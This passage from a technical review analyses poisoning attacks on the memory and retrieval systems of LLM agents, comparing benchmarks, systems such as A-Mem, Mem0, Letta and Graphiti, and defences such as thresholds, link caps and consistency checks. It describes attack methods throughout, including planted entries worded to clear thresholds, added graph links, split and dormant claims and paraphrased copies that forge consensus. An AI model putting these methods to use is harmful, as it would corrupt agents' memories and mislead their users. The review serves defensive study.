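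These links don't raise an entry's score. HNSW ranks the entries it visits by match score alone, as standard search does. But it can miss a planted document because the search never reaches it. Chen and colleagues tested Topic-FlipRAG, an earlier attack aimed at many questions on one topic. For the questions the attacker had written documents for, at least one of those documents appeared in the results less often under HNSW than under exact search. The difference was 8.6 percentage points in a collection of 500,000 documents and 17.4 points in a collection of a million.

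Chen and colleagues then designed an attack that takes account of the index. Most of its planted documents each match a different part of the topic, so the search might find one in several places. A few others cover the themes that all of them share. Since the index links embeddings that are close together, these shared themes should cause it to link the planted documents to one another. A search that reaches one is then likely to examine others. The attacker influences the index only through the wording of the documents.

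With 40 or 60 planted documents among two million from Wikipedia, the search returned at least one planted document for 72–74% of questions that the attacker hadn't seen, compared with 0.4–6.0% for the two earlier attacks. The model adopted the attacker's claim and recommended the attacker's product or method in 26–31% of all answers. The search returned planted documents less reliably in some specialist collections, where more genuine documents covered the same topic. In a medical collection of two million documents, it returned one for about half of the questions.

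Links account for only part of the difference between the new attack and the earlier ones. The new documents also cover more of the topic, which would help them under any search. Chen and colleagues report that the intended links formed in the index and improved retrieval there. The links would make no difference under exact search, which compares the query with every document and doesn't follow links.

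A planted document can displace a genuine one that matches the question better only if the HNSW search fails to visit the genuine document. Examining more candidates makes this less likely but slows the search somewhat. A personal memory with a few hundred entries can use exact search, so index links matter mainly for large stores that many people or agents share.

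## Does better retrieval mean greater exposure?

Larger result lists, extra search channels, priority signals and links can all bring a planted entry into the results. Dash and colleagues argue that writing to memory and retrieving from it more freely helps agents on long tasks and, for the same reason, makes them easier to poison. This comes close to saying that better retrieval means greater exposure, but whether that is true depends on what makes one search better than another.

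### Three ways to be better

Returning more entries can improve a search. If the store and the scores stay the same, the ten highest-scoring entries always include the top five, so raising *k*, the number of entries returned, can add a planted entry to the results but can't remove one. The share of queries that return a planted entry therefore rises or stays level. The answers may still improve, because the model also gets more genuine evidence.

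A search can also get better at finding relevant entries that have a low match score by relying on other signals, including some that a writer controls. This widens the range of entries the search could return, but the effect on exposure is less certain than with a larger *k*, because a promoted genuine entry may push out a planted one.

A search can also be better at telling useful entries from harmful ones, which lowers exposure because a planted entry loses its place in the results even when it is relevant. To do this, the search needs evidence of whether an entry deserves trust, such as who wrote it or how well earlier tasks went after the agent used it. Relevance isn't enough, because a competent attacker writes entries that are relevant to the targeted question.

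Most tests of memory systems don't measure how well the systems reject harmful entries. Suppose ten useful entries and ten planted ones rank just below the cutoff. One search promotes six of each, and another promotes six useful entries but only one planted entry. A test with no planted entries would give both searches the same score, because both recover the same six useful entries.

### Attacks designed for a simpler search

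A fair comparison of two systems looks at the worst that an attacker could do to each. If *s*(*a*, *T*) is the success rate of attack *a* on system *T*, and *A*<sub>B</sub> is the set of attacks that a writer can carry out with budget *B*, then

$$E_B(T) = \max_{a \in A_B} s(a,T)$$

No experiment can try every attack, so a measured success rate is a lower bound on *E*. Researchers designed many older attacks for standard search, where their measured success rates are probably close to the maximum. The same attacks may have success rates far below the maximum on an enhanced system.

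If an old attack does less damage to the enhanced system, we learn little about which system is more exposed. If it does more damage, that is good evidence that the enhanced system is, because an attack adapted to it would do at least as much. The earlier results on Thornton's hybrid search and on GRAGPoison show how large the difference can be.

### Agents that save and load more

Dash and colleagues base their claim on MPBench, their benchmark of 3,240 cases. HERMES did worse than OpenClaw both at keeping malicious text out of its memory and at ignoring it later. The gap in storage was widest for false facts that contained no instruction, of which HERMES stored 64.5% and OpenClaw 8.3%. They attribute the difference to HERMES's looser policy on what to save and to the low limit of 2,200 characters at which it condenses its memory.

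The benchmark measures later influence separately from storage. For each of the five attack types that apply to both agents, stored entries influenced HERMES about two to seven times as often as OpenClaw.

This comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of retrieval, because the two agents had stored different sets of entries and HERMES loads its persistent memory without a search. HERMES is an extreme case of admitting more entries, so its exposure doesn't show that finding low-match entries through search is unsafe. The agent with a search tool was safer, though perhaps partly because it didn't always use the tool.

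The attacker in these tests doesn't know what the memory contains. An attack worded for OpenClaw's search might narrow the gap, whereas an attack on HERMES needs no such adaptation.

*Hidden in Memory* tests the part of the claim about writing more cleanly. In one of its setups, a separate language model, the memory manager, decides what to save from each conversation. The researchers recorded six assistants handling 70 malicious documents each, then gave the same 420 transcripts to five different memory managers. Claude Haiku 4.5 saved the attacker's memory in 24.3% of cases and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in 63.8%. Only the manager differed, so its decisions about what to save account for the gap. The cautious managers often saved nothing in borderline cases, and the test didn't measure how much useful information they lost as a result.

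### Five memory systems, before and after adaptation

*MemoryDojo* compares five memory systems and, unlike most studies, adapts the attack to each one. An agent carries out a series of office, travel, banking or messaging tasks, each in a new session. One tool result in the first session contains the planted text. For every later task, the benchmark records whether the memory system returned any of that text, even reworded, and whether the agent did what the attacker wanted. The researchers then had a language model revise the planted text for each system, using a description of the system and the results of practice runs.

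| Memory system | What it returns | Later tasks with planted text retrieved (original → adapted) | Later tasks where the attack succeeded (original → adapted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | 5 notes, including linked ones | 89.8% → 93.4% | 21.0% → 44.0% |
| Memora | 10 results, plus linked episodes | 86.2% → 92.8% | 20.4% → 29.8% |
| Letta | 5 results from each of two searches, plus core memory | 64.9% → 72.2% | 15.3% → 46.3% |
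| Mem0 | 20 results | 56.7% → 71.7% | 7.9% → 21.0% |
| Graphiti | 10 relations | 33.4% → 30.6% | 7.8% → 9.3% |

A-Mem returned planted text much more often than Mem0, even though it returned only 5 entries and Mem0 returned up to 20, so the number of results doesn't explain these differences. The systems differ in what they store as an entry. A-Mem saves a whole session as one note, so the planted text comes back whenever the rest of the session matches the new task. Mem0 extracts separate facts and stored the original text in only 60.8% of runs, rising to 77.4% after adaptation.

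Dividing Mem0's retrieval rates by these storage rates gives about 93% both times. This is approximate, because storage is a share of runs and retrieval is a share of tasks, but it suggests that Mem0's search nearly always returned the text once it was stored, and that adaptation mainly helped the text get stored.

Graphiti was the least exposed system, although its search is one of the more elaborate, with several channels and a reranker. It kept the planted text in at least 98% of runs, but its search returns extracted relations rather than the original text. In a banking run that the researchers inspected, the store held an exact copy of the malicious instruction, but the search returned relations that did not include it. Graphiti's form of storage seems to have protected it more than its ranking did.

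Memora gives a direct example of promotion. In one run, its main search returned 12 facts and missed the planted text, but the system also followed links from those facts to the episodes they came from. One harmless fact led to the episode containing the malicious instruction, so the agent received that instruction. The paper presents this run as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often links had this effect.

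Letta had the third-worst result with the original attack text, but the adapted text succeeded on more of Letta's later tasks than on any other system's. Most of the increase came after retrieval. Among tasks where Letta had returned planted text, the success rate rose from 23.6% to 64.1%. In one run that the researchers traced, the instruction had entered Letta's core memory, which the agent receives in every session without a search. Like HERMES, Letta is exposed partly because the agent receives some of its memory without any selection step.

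Graphiti's low figures are less reassuring than they appear. The adapted text was no easier to retrieve than the original, so revising it did not exploit Graphiti's search. But ShadowMerge succeeded 80% of the time in its small check on the same product. The two tests differ in their tasks and in how much the attacker knows about the later question, but they show how much a result can depend on the attack used.

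The ranking also depends on the language model. The researchers ran the adapted texts on four models. Graphiti was the least exposed system with all four, but the most exposed was Letta with one model, Memora with two and A-Mem with the fourth. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Letta returned planted text for every later task, but the agent followed it in only 15% of those tasks.

### Remembering more and admitting more

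In another part of the benchmark, each memory system first processed a history of about 50 ordinary conversations. The agent then worked through a series of tasks drawn from all four fields, again with planted text in the first task, and finally answered a question about the history. This test comes closer than the other comparisons here to comparing a memory system's quality with its exposure.

| Memory system | Questions about the history answered correctly | Later tasks with planted text retrieved | Later tasks where the attack succeeded |
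|---|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | 76.9% | 38.0% | 4.7% |
| Memora | 75.0% | 44.2% | 5.3% |
| Graphiti | 70.2% | 5.3% | 1.5% |
| Letta | 65.2% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 64.4% | 19.4% | 2.6% |

The two systems with the best recall of the history were also the two most exposed, which fits the claim, but the other three systems don't fit it. Graphiti answered more questions than Mem0 but returned planted text only about a quarter as often. Five systems and 31 histories with one question each are too few to establish a trend. The comparison does show that a system can have good recall without high exposure, at least against these attacks.

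Every system was also less exposed with the ordinary conversations than in the same tasks without them. The drop was largest for Letta, whose retrieval rate for planted text fell from 55.7% to 7.9%. *MemoryDojo* attributes the general decline to more competition in retrieval, and suggests that for Letta the existing memories also affected what entered core memory. Tests on nearly empty memory stores therefore tend to overstate the exposure of an agent that someone has used for months.

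### Linked notes and flat lists

In *ER-MIA*, Piehl, Xi and colleagues (2026) found that A-Mem, which links related notes, was harder to poison than Mem0, whose entries form a mostly flat list. They attacked both systems using the LoCoMo questions and measured the drop in the F1 word-overlap score. The result is evidence against the idea that links add to a memory's exposure.

In one set of attacks, the attacker had seen past conversations but didn't know the later questions. They planted altered versions of existing memories, such as versions that contradicted the originals or told the model not to discuss the subject. With Llama 3.2 as the answering model, the eight attacks lowered A-Mem's average score by 6–27% and Mem0's by 38–73%. Without an attack, the two systems had scored about the same on multi-hop and temporal questions, while A-Mem did better on single-hop questions and Mem0 on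 open-domain ones.

With GPT-oss-20b as the answering model, A-Mem scored higher than Mem0 in every category before the attacks. Three of the attacks also did far less damage to A-Mem, lowering its average score by less than 5%, compared with 51–72% for Mem0.

The gap between A-Mem and Mem0 nearly disappeared when the attacker knew the questions and planted one memory for each, which repeated the question and gave a false answer. Across three models, A-Mem's average score fell by 40–48% and Mem0's by 44–52%. With two planted memories per question, A-Mem's score fell more than Mem0's on one of the models. A-Mem's resistance therefore depended heavily on the type of attack.

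Even these attacks weren't adapted to A-Mem's links. All of them rely on planted memories that resemble either existing memories or the question, and Piehl and colleagues describe both systems as retrieving by similarity. They mention that an attacker might exploit A-Mem's links to favour false notes or hide correct ones, but they didn't test this. Their results measure how well A-Mem withstands attacks on ordinary similarity search, but not any exposure the links add.

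The tests don't show whether A-Mem's links caused its better results. Piehl and colleagues suggest that the links and structured notes may dilute the effect of a planted memory. They also point out that Mem0 uses a language model to decide whether new information should update or delete an existing memory, so a planted statement could cause Mem0 to delete a correct one. The two systems used different embedding models as well, and no test varied these features separately.

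The experiment is a weak test of the effect of a larger *k*, because Mem0's search already returned a planted memory for at least 98% of questions when *k* was 10. Raising *k* to 30 worsened Mem0's overall score under attack by less than two points.

### Graph search and the attacks built for it

*GraphRAG-LTM* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared plain and graph search over document collections, using the same questions. Several older attacks did much less damage to the graph system. In one configuration, PoisonedRAG lowered the graph system's answer score only from 55.8 to 51.6.

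The researchers then designed attacks on the graph system itself. Its search uses matching passages as seeds and gathers evidence through the relations extracted from them. One attack changes words in the user's query but keeps its meaning similar, so that the search no longer picks the right seeds. When the attacker had access to the internals of the embedding model, this attack cut the score in the same configuration to 28.6. Deleting links between passages as well lowered it to 27.4.

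These results show how much a graph search depends on its seeds. Deleting links lowered performance by less than one additional point on average across three sets of questions and three embedding models. The results don't show how exposed the system is to planted entries, because someone who can only write to the store can't edit the user's query or delete links from the graph. A planted entry that replaced a genuine seed might do similar damage, but Tang and colleagues didn't plant any entries in their attacks.

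The graph system's resistance to older attacks also depended on the model that wrote the answers. One of these attacks, prompt injection, gives the model malicious instructions. It lowered the average score from 30.8 to 23.6 with Llama 3 and roughly halved it with Qwen3, from 36.4 to 18.5.

### Letting a model choose the memories

A language model can replace embedding search for selecting memories. Like a reranker, it can find a relevant note that shares no wording with the request, which should also make planted entries with a low match score more likely to be selected. Unlike a plain top-*k* search, it can return nothing when no memory is relevant.

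In its main retrieval tests, *Hidden in Memory* used a model to select memories. The researchers added false memories about the user to a pool of harmless ones and started a new session. Half of the later requests related to the false memory, and half did not.

| | Related requests | Unrelated requests |
|---|---|---|
| Selector returned the false memory, conversations | 90–95% | 3–8% |
| Selector returned the false memory, agent tasks | 94–98% | 13–18% |
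| Assistant acted on it once it was in context, conversations | 42–85% | 0–6% |
| Assistant acted on it once it was in context, agent tasks | 60–89% | 6–17% |

The ranges cover six assistants. If the system had put every memory into the context, as some assistants do, the model would have received the false memory with every request. The selector kept the false memory out for most unrelated requests, but for almost no related ones.

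One would expect this from a search that measures relevance well but can't detect harm. A false memory about where the user wants exported files sent is relevant to a request to export a file. The selector therefore limits how many tasks one false memory can affect, but gives little protection on the tasks the attacker cares about. When the researchers ran the whole attack, including the storage step, it succeeded on at most 5% of unrelated requests and up to 74% of related ones.

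The assistants themselves also filtered memories, and rarely acted on a false memory that had nothing to do with the conversation. They were more likely to act on one in agent tasks, so keeping unrelated memories out of the context matters more there.

The researchers reworded the false memories to raise their embedding similarity to likely requests, not to influence a model that selects memories. The rates for related requests could hardly have been higher. The low rates for unrelated requests are less certain, because a false memory that sounded like a general rule about the user might lead the selector to choose it for many more tasks.

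### A narrower claim

The evidence doesn't show that better retrieval, as memory benchmarks measure it, means greater exposure. A narrower claim is easier to defend: if two searches are equally good at telling planted entries from genuine ones, the one that admits more entries, or gives more weight to signals that whoever writes an entry can control, is more exposed.

The part about admitting more entries follows almost directly from how a cutoff works. The part about signals rests mainly on the experiments with mention counts and added links in earlier sections, where one writer's changes moved entries across the cutoff. Comparisons between whole memory systems add little evidence for it, because those systems also differ in what they store, what form they return it in, and whether some of it reaches the model without a search.

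A direct test would vary the strength of one kind of enhancement while keeping the memory system and the genuine entries the same. At each strength, the researchers would adapt the attack again and count the useful and planted entries that the enhancement promoted. If both counts rose together, better recall would have brought greater exposure. If only the useful count rose, the search would have become better at telling useful entries from planted ones, without making the memory easier to poison.

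## Limits on how far retrieval may promote an entry

If writers can promote an entry by raising signals other than its match to the query, operators can limit how much those signals count. Most such limits use only scores and links, so they work even when the system keeps no record of who wrote each entry. But a limit that keeps a planted entry from rising in the ranking does the same to a genuine entry with the same scores.

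### A minimum match score

A search can drop any entry whose match score is below a fixed threshold, however large its boost. This prevents promotion from far below the cutoff. It also stops the search from returning a full list of results when the store holds nothing relevant.

Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, measured the drawbacks of such a threshold. They gave assistants short lists of facts about a user, ten on average, followed by a question. Some questions called for the facts. Others tested for cross-domain leakage, where a fact from one part of the user's life distorts an answer about another, or for sycophancy, where the assistant endorses the user's mistaken belief. In one experiment, the system passed on only the facts whose cosine similarity to the question exceeded the threshold.

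| Average failure rate | Threshold 0 | Threshold 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-domain leakage | 50% | 0% |
| Sycophancy | 88% | 14% |
| Failure to use helpful facts | 20% | 97% |

At a threshold of 0.6, every model failed to make full use of the helpful facts at least 94% of the time. The assistants evidently had almost no memory to work with, which would explain why nothing leaked. The experiment included no attacks, so it shows how much a strict threshold limits the use of helpful facts but not how well it protects against planted ones.

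Pulipaka and colleagues also had a language model choose the facts. Failures to use helpful facts rose less, from 19% to 27%, but leakage fell only to 31% and sycophancy barely changed.

A strict threshold cancels the enhancement because the two have opposite purposes. Let *c*₀(*q*) be the cutoff in standard search and τ the threshold. The enhancement can then promote only entries whose match score satisfies

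$$\tau \le m(q,e) < c_0(q)$$

If τ is as high as *c*₀(*q*), no entry satisfies this, and the search can return only what standard search would have returned. A lower threshold allows some promotion. In the invented example with link activation, a threshold of 0.40 would exclude the planted entry, whose match was 0.35, and any genuine entry that matched as weakly. SYNAPSE did well on questions whose evidence had a similarity below 0.3, and a threshold of 0.3 would have excluded that evidence.

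The right threshold also depends on the embedding model. In *Embedding Inference Attack*, Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte (2026) tested thresholds as a defence against attackers who try to identify which model a search uses. They measured the effect on a standard set of web questions, with up to 1,000 results per question.

| Embedding model | Relevant documents found, no threshold | Threshold 0.6 | Threshold 0.75 | Documents returned per question at 0.75 |
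|---|---|---|---|---|
| e5-large-v2 | 97.8% | 97.8% | 97.8% | 999 |
| gtr-t5-base | 97.9% | 97.9% | 76.9% | 37 |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 96.5% | 81.8% | 39.4% | 12 |
| LaBSE | 54.2% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 0 |

The threshold did not hurt performance with e5-large-v2 because it excluded almost no documents, but the same value removed nearly all of them with LaBSE. An operator who changes the embedding model therefore has to set the threshold again.

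An attacker who knows the threshold can word the planted entry to match just above it and rely on the boost to promote it. In the invented example, that means raising the match from 0.35 to 0.40, still well below the genuine entry's 0.55. The attacker now needs some idea of what users will ask, so one entry can no longer serve unrelated tasks. *Hidden in Memory* found false memories most effective when they resembled useful context, such as a preference or a workflow requirement, and such wording also tends to raise the match score, so the attacker loses little on the targeted task.

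### Gates on the top score

A confidence gate rejects the whole set of results when the best score is too low. SYNAPSE uses one and declines to answer if the top-ranked node's activation is below 0.12. Jiang and colleagues report that the gate raised the F1 score from 67.2 to 96.6 on questions about things the user had never mentioned. The average on other questions barely changed, from 40.3 to 40.5.

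This gate doesn't stop a planted entry that an attacker has boosted. The gate checks activation, which links raise, so a boosted entry at the top of the results passes more easily than it would have without the boost. In the earlier SYNAPSE example, a single link from a strongly activated node with few other links brought its neighbour's activation to about 0.23 in one round. If a genuine entry is at the top, the gate lets the whole set through, including any planted entry lower down. The attacker may also benefit when the store has no genuine entry on the subject, because the planted entry can turn a refusal into a confident answer.

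Raising the gate's threshold doesn't help if wrong results already score high. In *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026), a study of methods for updating what a model knows, moving the threshold from 0.85 to 0.97 changed no decisions, because the wrong retrievals already had confidence scores above 0.97. *MAM-AI* (2026), which describes a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, found no similarity cutoff that kept the good passages and dropped the bad ones. Only about a fifth of the retrieved passages were relevant.

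A gate can work when wrong evidence looks unrelated to the question. In *MedFabric* (2026), which tests detectors of fabricated medical text, correct passages had an average similarity of 0.37 to the question and wrong ones 0.03. Declining the low-scoring cases raised the detector's F1 score on the rest from 61.0 to 74.2. An attacker can remove the difference this gate relies on by wording an entry to match the question or by boosting its score.

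Some gates use the pattern of scores instead of the top score. The inputs in *Predictable Failure in Multi-Hop Retrieval* (2026) include the gap between the best two results, how evenly the scores are spread, and how far the best result is above the average of the top 50. A similar predictor in the knowledge-updating study separated reliable from unreliable retrievals well on a dataset not used to train it (an AUROC of 0.956, where 1 is perfect). Its most influential feature was the score of the best competing candidate, with a high score lowering the predicted reliability.

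Neither gate was built to resist an attacker. A boost that put the planted entry far ahead of its rivals would make it look like a reliable result. A planted entry that scored just below the correct one would make a reliable result look doubtful, and the system might then refuse to answer a question it could have answered.

### Capping the weight of a link

In a graph memory, an operator might limit the weight of any one link. By the capture formula in the section on links, a new link of weight *W* receives the fraction *W*/(*W* + str(*s*)) of the score leaving seed *s*. This fraction approaches 1 as *W* grows, so a writer can capture at most (1 − α)π(*s*) at this seed. A link of weight 1 already receives 1/(1 + str(*s*)) of that maximum.

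| Total weight of the seed's existing links | Link of weight 1 | Weight 4 | Weight 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 80% | 94% |
| 3 | 25% | 57% | 84% |
| 20 | 5% | 17% | 44% |

If a seed has one existing link of weight 1, a cap of 1 still lets the writer reach half of the maximum. The cap limits the writer more at a seed with many links, where a new link of ordinary weight captures little.

*Selection Integrity for LLM Graph Memory* reports the same flattening. On a graph built for 1,000 multi-hop questions, added links changed the selection for 35% of the queries answered through the graph at weight 1, 67% at weight 4, 83% at weight 16 and 94% at weight 120. With HippoRAG2's default models, the figures were 23% at weight 1 and 92% at weight 120. A cap at weight 1 would therefore help against very heavy links but leave many queries exposed. How much it would reduce recall is unknown, because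 the researchers varied the attacker's links and did not test a cap. The reduction should be small if nearly all genuine links have similar weights, and larger if the system uses weight to record how often two things occur together.

An attacker can respond by adding more links. Sixteen links of weight 1 take as much score from a seed's old neighbours as one link of weight 16, although they may spread it over sixteen destinations. SYNAPSE keeps at most 15 incoming links per node to stop the graph from growing too large, but that wouldn't prevent a planted entry from rising through one link from a seed with few other links.

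### Capping one writer's share

A system can also cap the share of an entity's total link weight that any one writer may hold. Unlike the other limits here, this cap requires a record of who added each link, but it does not require deciding whom to trust.

*Selection Integrity* tested a 25% cap using memories built from two-person conversations, where one speaker attacked the other's searches. The table shows how often the correct record stayed in the top five across 665 questions. Light links have a weight of 4 and heavy links 120.

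| What the attacker's links point to | No defence | 25% cap |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong record, heavy links | 50.5% | 50.7% |
| One wrong entity, light links | 58.5% | 54.1% |
| One wrong entity, heavy links | 55.0% | 52.8% |
| Several wrong entities, light links | 58.9% | 55.5% |
| Several wrong entities, heavy links | 54.9% | 53.2% |
| An entity in the correct record, heavy links | 48.4% | 58.2% |

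The cap helped substantially against one attack, made almost no difference to another, and left the victim worse off than having no defence in the other four. It also lowered recall by 1.9 points when there was no attack. The paper's summary, that the cap weakens the attack without stopping it, therefore overstates the benefit. With the attack links deleted, the correct record stayed in the top five for 59.1% of questions, so the light links had done little damage that the cap could have prevented.

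The drawback is clear in a conversation between two people. Each speaker will often account for more than a quarter of an entity's links without doing anything wrong, and more than half of the questions needed something the other speaker had said.

The capture formula explains why the cap barely affected the attack on a single record. If a writer holds at most a share τ of each seed's links, the capture can't exceed

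$$\tau\,(1-\alpha)\sum_s \pi(s)$$

In the worked case from the section on links, the maximum capture was 0.008 and the boundary gap was 0.00076. A 25% cap would allow a capture of 0.002, more than twice the gap, and a 10% cap would allow 0.0008, still slightly more than the gap. In the experiment, a 10% cap did worse than the 25% cap against five of the six attacks and lowered recall by 4.1 points.

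An attacker who controls several accounts can collect a share for each one. Under a 25% cap, two accounts could together hold half of a seed's links, so the cap's protection depends on how well the system checks identity.

### Capping the whole boost

An operator can instead limit the total that links and other signals may add to a score. Links then can't close a gap larger than the limit, as long as content alone decides which entries are candidates.

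A cap on the retrieval boost helps only if it is low. SYNAPSE's activation can't exceed 1, but with weights of 0.5 for match and 0.3 for activation, it can make up for a cosine similarity 0.6 lower than a rival's. To limit this to 0.1, the operator would have to reduce the weight of activation to 0.05, and the same limit would then apply to genuine entries such as the schedule conflict. The operator could also lower the weight on general connectedness, another part of the boost, from 0.2 to 0.1. This should have little effect on performance, which Jiang and colleagues report changed little when that weight varied between 0.1 and 0.3.

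*Selection Integrity* classified ten search methods in existing memory systems by whether links could bring in new candidates and whether links' contribution to the score could keep growing, and found five exposed. One of them, Microsoft GraphRAG's local search, ranks passages by how many relationships cite them, with no upper limit. Adding one relationship brought a wrong passage into the model's context for 63% of queries. Graphiti's rank fusion of keyword and embedding results doesn't use links, and added links changed none of 135 selections. That result doesn't cover planted text that ranks moderately well in both keyword and embedding search.

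A cap on the number of candidates can create a vulnerability, because a writer can fill it. Mem0's graph search collects at most 100 relations around the entities in the query and then ranks them by keywords. When a writer added 100 or more relations to an entity, the search failed to collect the correct relation for half of the queries.

### Separate places for promoted entries

An operator could also reserve some of the *k* places for promoted entries. With ten places, seven might go to the entries with the highest match scores and three to the best of the rest by final score. No boost could then displace the first seven, so if the fact that answered a question was among them, resubmitting other facts to raise their mention counts would not remove it.

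This arrangement never makes promotion easier than ranking all the entries together by final score would. Suppose a planted entry isn't among the seven best matches and would miss the top ten in a joint ranking. At least ten entries then have higher final scores. At most seven of them can take the places for the best matches, so at least three remain to fill the reserved places and keep the planted entry out.

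Existing systems separate places in other ways. In the tests of Graphiti in *Beyond Memory Leaderboards*, the limit on results applied separately to each type of result. *More Context, Same Budget* (2026) examines reserved places directly by comparing two methods under the same limits on items and text. One uses the whole context budget for the highest-ranked items, and the other keeps part of it for items linked to them. The paper compares how often each method retrieves all the evidence for an answer, not how well each resists planted entries. Reserved places are still a proposal as a defence against promotion.

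These limits would mainly hurt answers to questions that need several poorly matching entries, because only three could be promoted. An attacker would try to take one of the three places, which may be enough because the model can act on a single false entry. The false entry would also leave one fewer place for genuine ones.

The system might reduce this risk by labelling promoted entries as indirectly related and telling the model not to act on them without confirmation. The closest test is in *Membrane* (2026), which describes a memory that helps a safety filter recognise harmful requests. The filter receives every retrieved entry as non-authoritative context. When an attacker wrote false entries directly into the store, harmful requests got past the filter at most 2.5% of the time, compared with 2.1% when the memory was clean.

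That is weak evidence for marking, because the filter rarely received a false entry. False entries appeared in fewer than one in ten sets of results, and a separate check removed more than a third of those. Pulipaka and colleagues also tried a prompt that told assistants to ignore irrelevant memories and never to treat the user's beliefs as fact. It worked well for GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick remained highly sycophantic. The effectiveness of a label on promoted entries would probably also vary by model.

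### Finding exposed queries before an attack

An operator can estimate exposure without changing the search. For a graph memory that uses personalised PageRank, the operator can apply the flip condition to a sample of queries on the current graph, assuming new links of a chosen weight.

The chosen weight matters. If a writer may add links of any weight, the condition for exposure becomes

$$m_k - \pi(w) < (1-\alpha)\sum_s \pi(s)$$

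On the four graphs in *Selection Integrity*, this covered 84–97% of the queries answered through the graph. The prediction was accurate, since links of weight 120 changed the selection for 88–98%, but a list of nearly every query is little help to an operator. An audit at the weight of an ordinary link flags fewer queries.

In the test with predictions fixed in advance, the audit rated a query whose selection changed as more exposed than one whose selection didn't about 99% of the time. In most of the changes it missed, the expected gain was between 75% and 100% of the gap. An operator who prefers false alarms to missed queries could therefore flag every query whose expected gain is above 75% of the gap.

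The audit also helped identify where a changed selection would harm the answer. In a test on conversation memories, the researchers took questions that the model answered correctly and attacked them with links of eight different weights. No answer became wrong in the 316 cases below the predicted threshold, although the selection changed in 18% of them. In the 1,372 cases above the threshold, 8.1% of the answers became wrong.

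The calculation requires realistic queries, which an operator can take from logs, and a guess about which record an attacker would promote. It also assumes that no attacker has already added links to the graph. The audit treats any such links as genuine and may miss the queries they affect. An attacker who can read the graph can run the same calculation to find the easiest targets.

The audit does not reduce recall until the operator acts on its results. The operator could use standard search for exposed queries, which removes the influence of links but also the benefit of the enhancement. Even links of ordinary weight exposed so many queries in this study that the operator would lose much of the graph's benefit.

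## Checks on who wrote an entry and what it says

To tell a planted entry from a genuine one with the same scores, a memory system has to check what the entry says or who wrote it. It can check the content when it stores an entry or when it retrieves one. It can use the writer's identity as another ranking signal, or as a condition an entry must meet before it is ranked.

### Checking what an entry says before storing it

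A check at storage runs before anyone knows which request will retrieve an entry or which other entries will be retrieved with it. In an example from Gao and colleagues, an attacker mentions in separate conversations that a company has two environments for running its software, that the new one is faster, and that it has a particular address. Each remark looks harmless, but an agent that retrieves all three may send the company's software to the attacker.

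The researchers tried a range of checks against single harmful claims, split claims and dormant entries. The table shows how often the agents gave the attacker's intended answer, averaged over ten models.

| Check | Single harmful claim | Split claim | Dormant entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% |
| Filter for unusually novel entries | 41.1% | 20.4% | 54.1% |
| Language model as judge, at storage | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% |
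| Consistency check, at storage | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
| Several checks combined | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% |

The consistency check cut the success rate of single claims by about nine-tenths, split claims by more than half, and dormant entries by nearly two-thirds. These figures support the conclusion that checks at storage are less effective against split and dormant attacks, which is milder than the paper's conclusion that they have a structural blind spot for such attacks. Some dormant entries are suspicious before anything triggers them. For example, one entry in the paper tells the agent to copy a monthly financial report to an outside address, which a careful check might flag.

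The researchers also removed planted entries from the search results and ran the same requests again. For split claims, the separate effects of removing two pieces added up to more than the effect of removing both together, as expected if the false claim needs every piece. Dormant entries influenced the answer more when their trigger was present. A check that examines one entry when it is stored can't detect either effect.

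None of the checks in the table lowered accuracy on ordinary tasks by more than 0.7 percentage points, but a filter that rejects text to which a language model assigns a low probability lowered it from 94.4% to 61.3%. With that filter, single harmful claims also succeeded slightly more often than with no check, perhaps because the filter had removed genuine entries that contradicted them.

Plain false statements are harder to catch. The system in *Utility Under Attack* checks each new entry in four stages: it validates the format, looks for passwords and other private data, applies rules for known kinds of malicious instruction, and can use a language model to classify the text. It rejected none of the 360 fabricated memories in the attack described earlier.

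The same four stages caught 83.2% of a set of malicious instructions hidden in tool results, so they can catch some kinds of attack. That configuration also raised false alarms on 3.5% of harmless text containing suspicious words. The paper's abstract reports the 83.2% alongside a false alarm rate of 1.5%, which comes from a different configuration. Without the language model, the system caught 62.0% of the malicious instructions, all through the stage that looks for private data, while the rules written to detect malicious instructions caught none.

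*Utility Under Attack* argues that a better check on content alone wouldn't help, because a false statement about how many playlists a user has reads just like a true one. This is convincing for a check that sees only the new entry. But the memory store already held the correct number, so a check that compared new entries with old ones could have detected the conflict. The system would still have to decide which number was right, since the user might have added playlists.

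*ConsistencyGate* (2026) describes a check that decides which extracted facts enter an agent's memory. The paper measures contamination as the share of stored facts that misstate their source text, so an accurate record of an attacker's lie does not count as contamination. A check built to this standard could prevent extraction errors and still admit most planted entries.

### Checking again at retrieval

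A check at retrieval can use the request and the other results. It could detect that three individually harmless remarks together form an instruction, or that a dormant entry is about to affect a payment. But the system has to repeat the check for every request.

A-MemGuard, a defence of this kind, compares the retrieved memories and looks for a consensus among them. Li, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-Mem*, tested it on 2,999 attack cases from the benchmark by Dash and colleagues. They counted an attack as successful if the agent's answer endorsed or acted on the planted memory. A-MemGuard reduced the success rate from 26.7% to 13.1% with GPT-5.6-terra, but only from 49.8% to 41.0% with GPT-4o-mini.

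It also made the agent worse at remembering. On LoCoMo, with no attack, accuracy fell from 50.2% to 38.1% with GPT-5.6-terra and by more than half with two other models. Part of the loss may occur because many genuine facts appear only once in a conversation, so nothing else in the memory can confirm them. The checks also increased language model calls by 88%.

An attacker can try to create a consensus by planting several versions of the same claim. With GPT-4o-mini, attacks on A-MemGuard succeeded 36.0% of the time with three paraphrased copies and 68.1% with five. Li and colleagues attribute the rise to the copies becoming the consensus. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from one model, and the success rate in that model also rose without any defence, from 45.1% to 76.5%. With GPT-5.6-terra, A-MemGuard did slightly better against five copies than against three.

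A-MemGuard also failed against the attack in which one speaker's contradiction makes the system expire another speaker's fact. In a test reported in *Selection Integrity for LLM Graph Memory*, it prevented none of the resulting wrong answers, because the remaining facts were genuine.

### Trust as one term in the score

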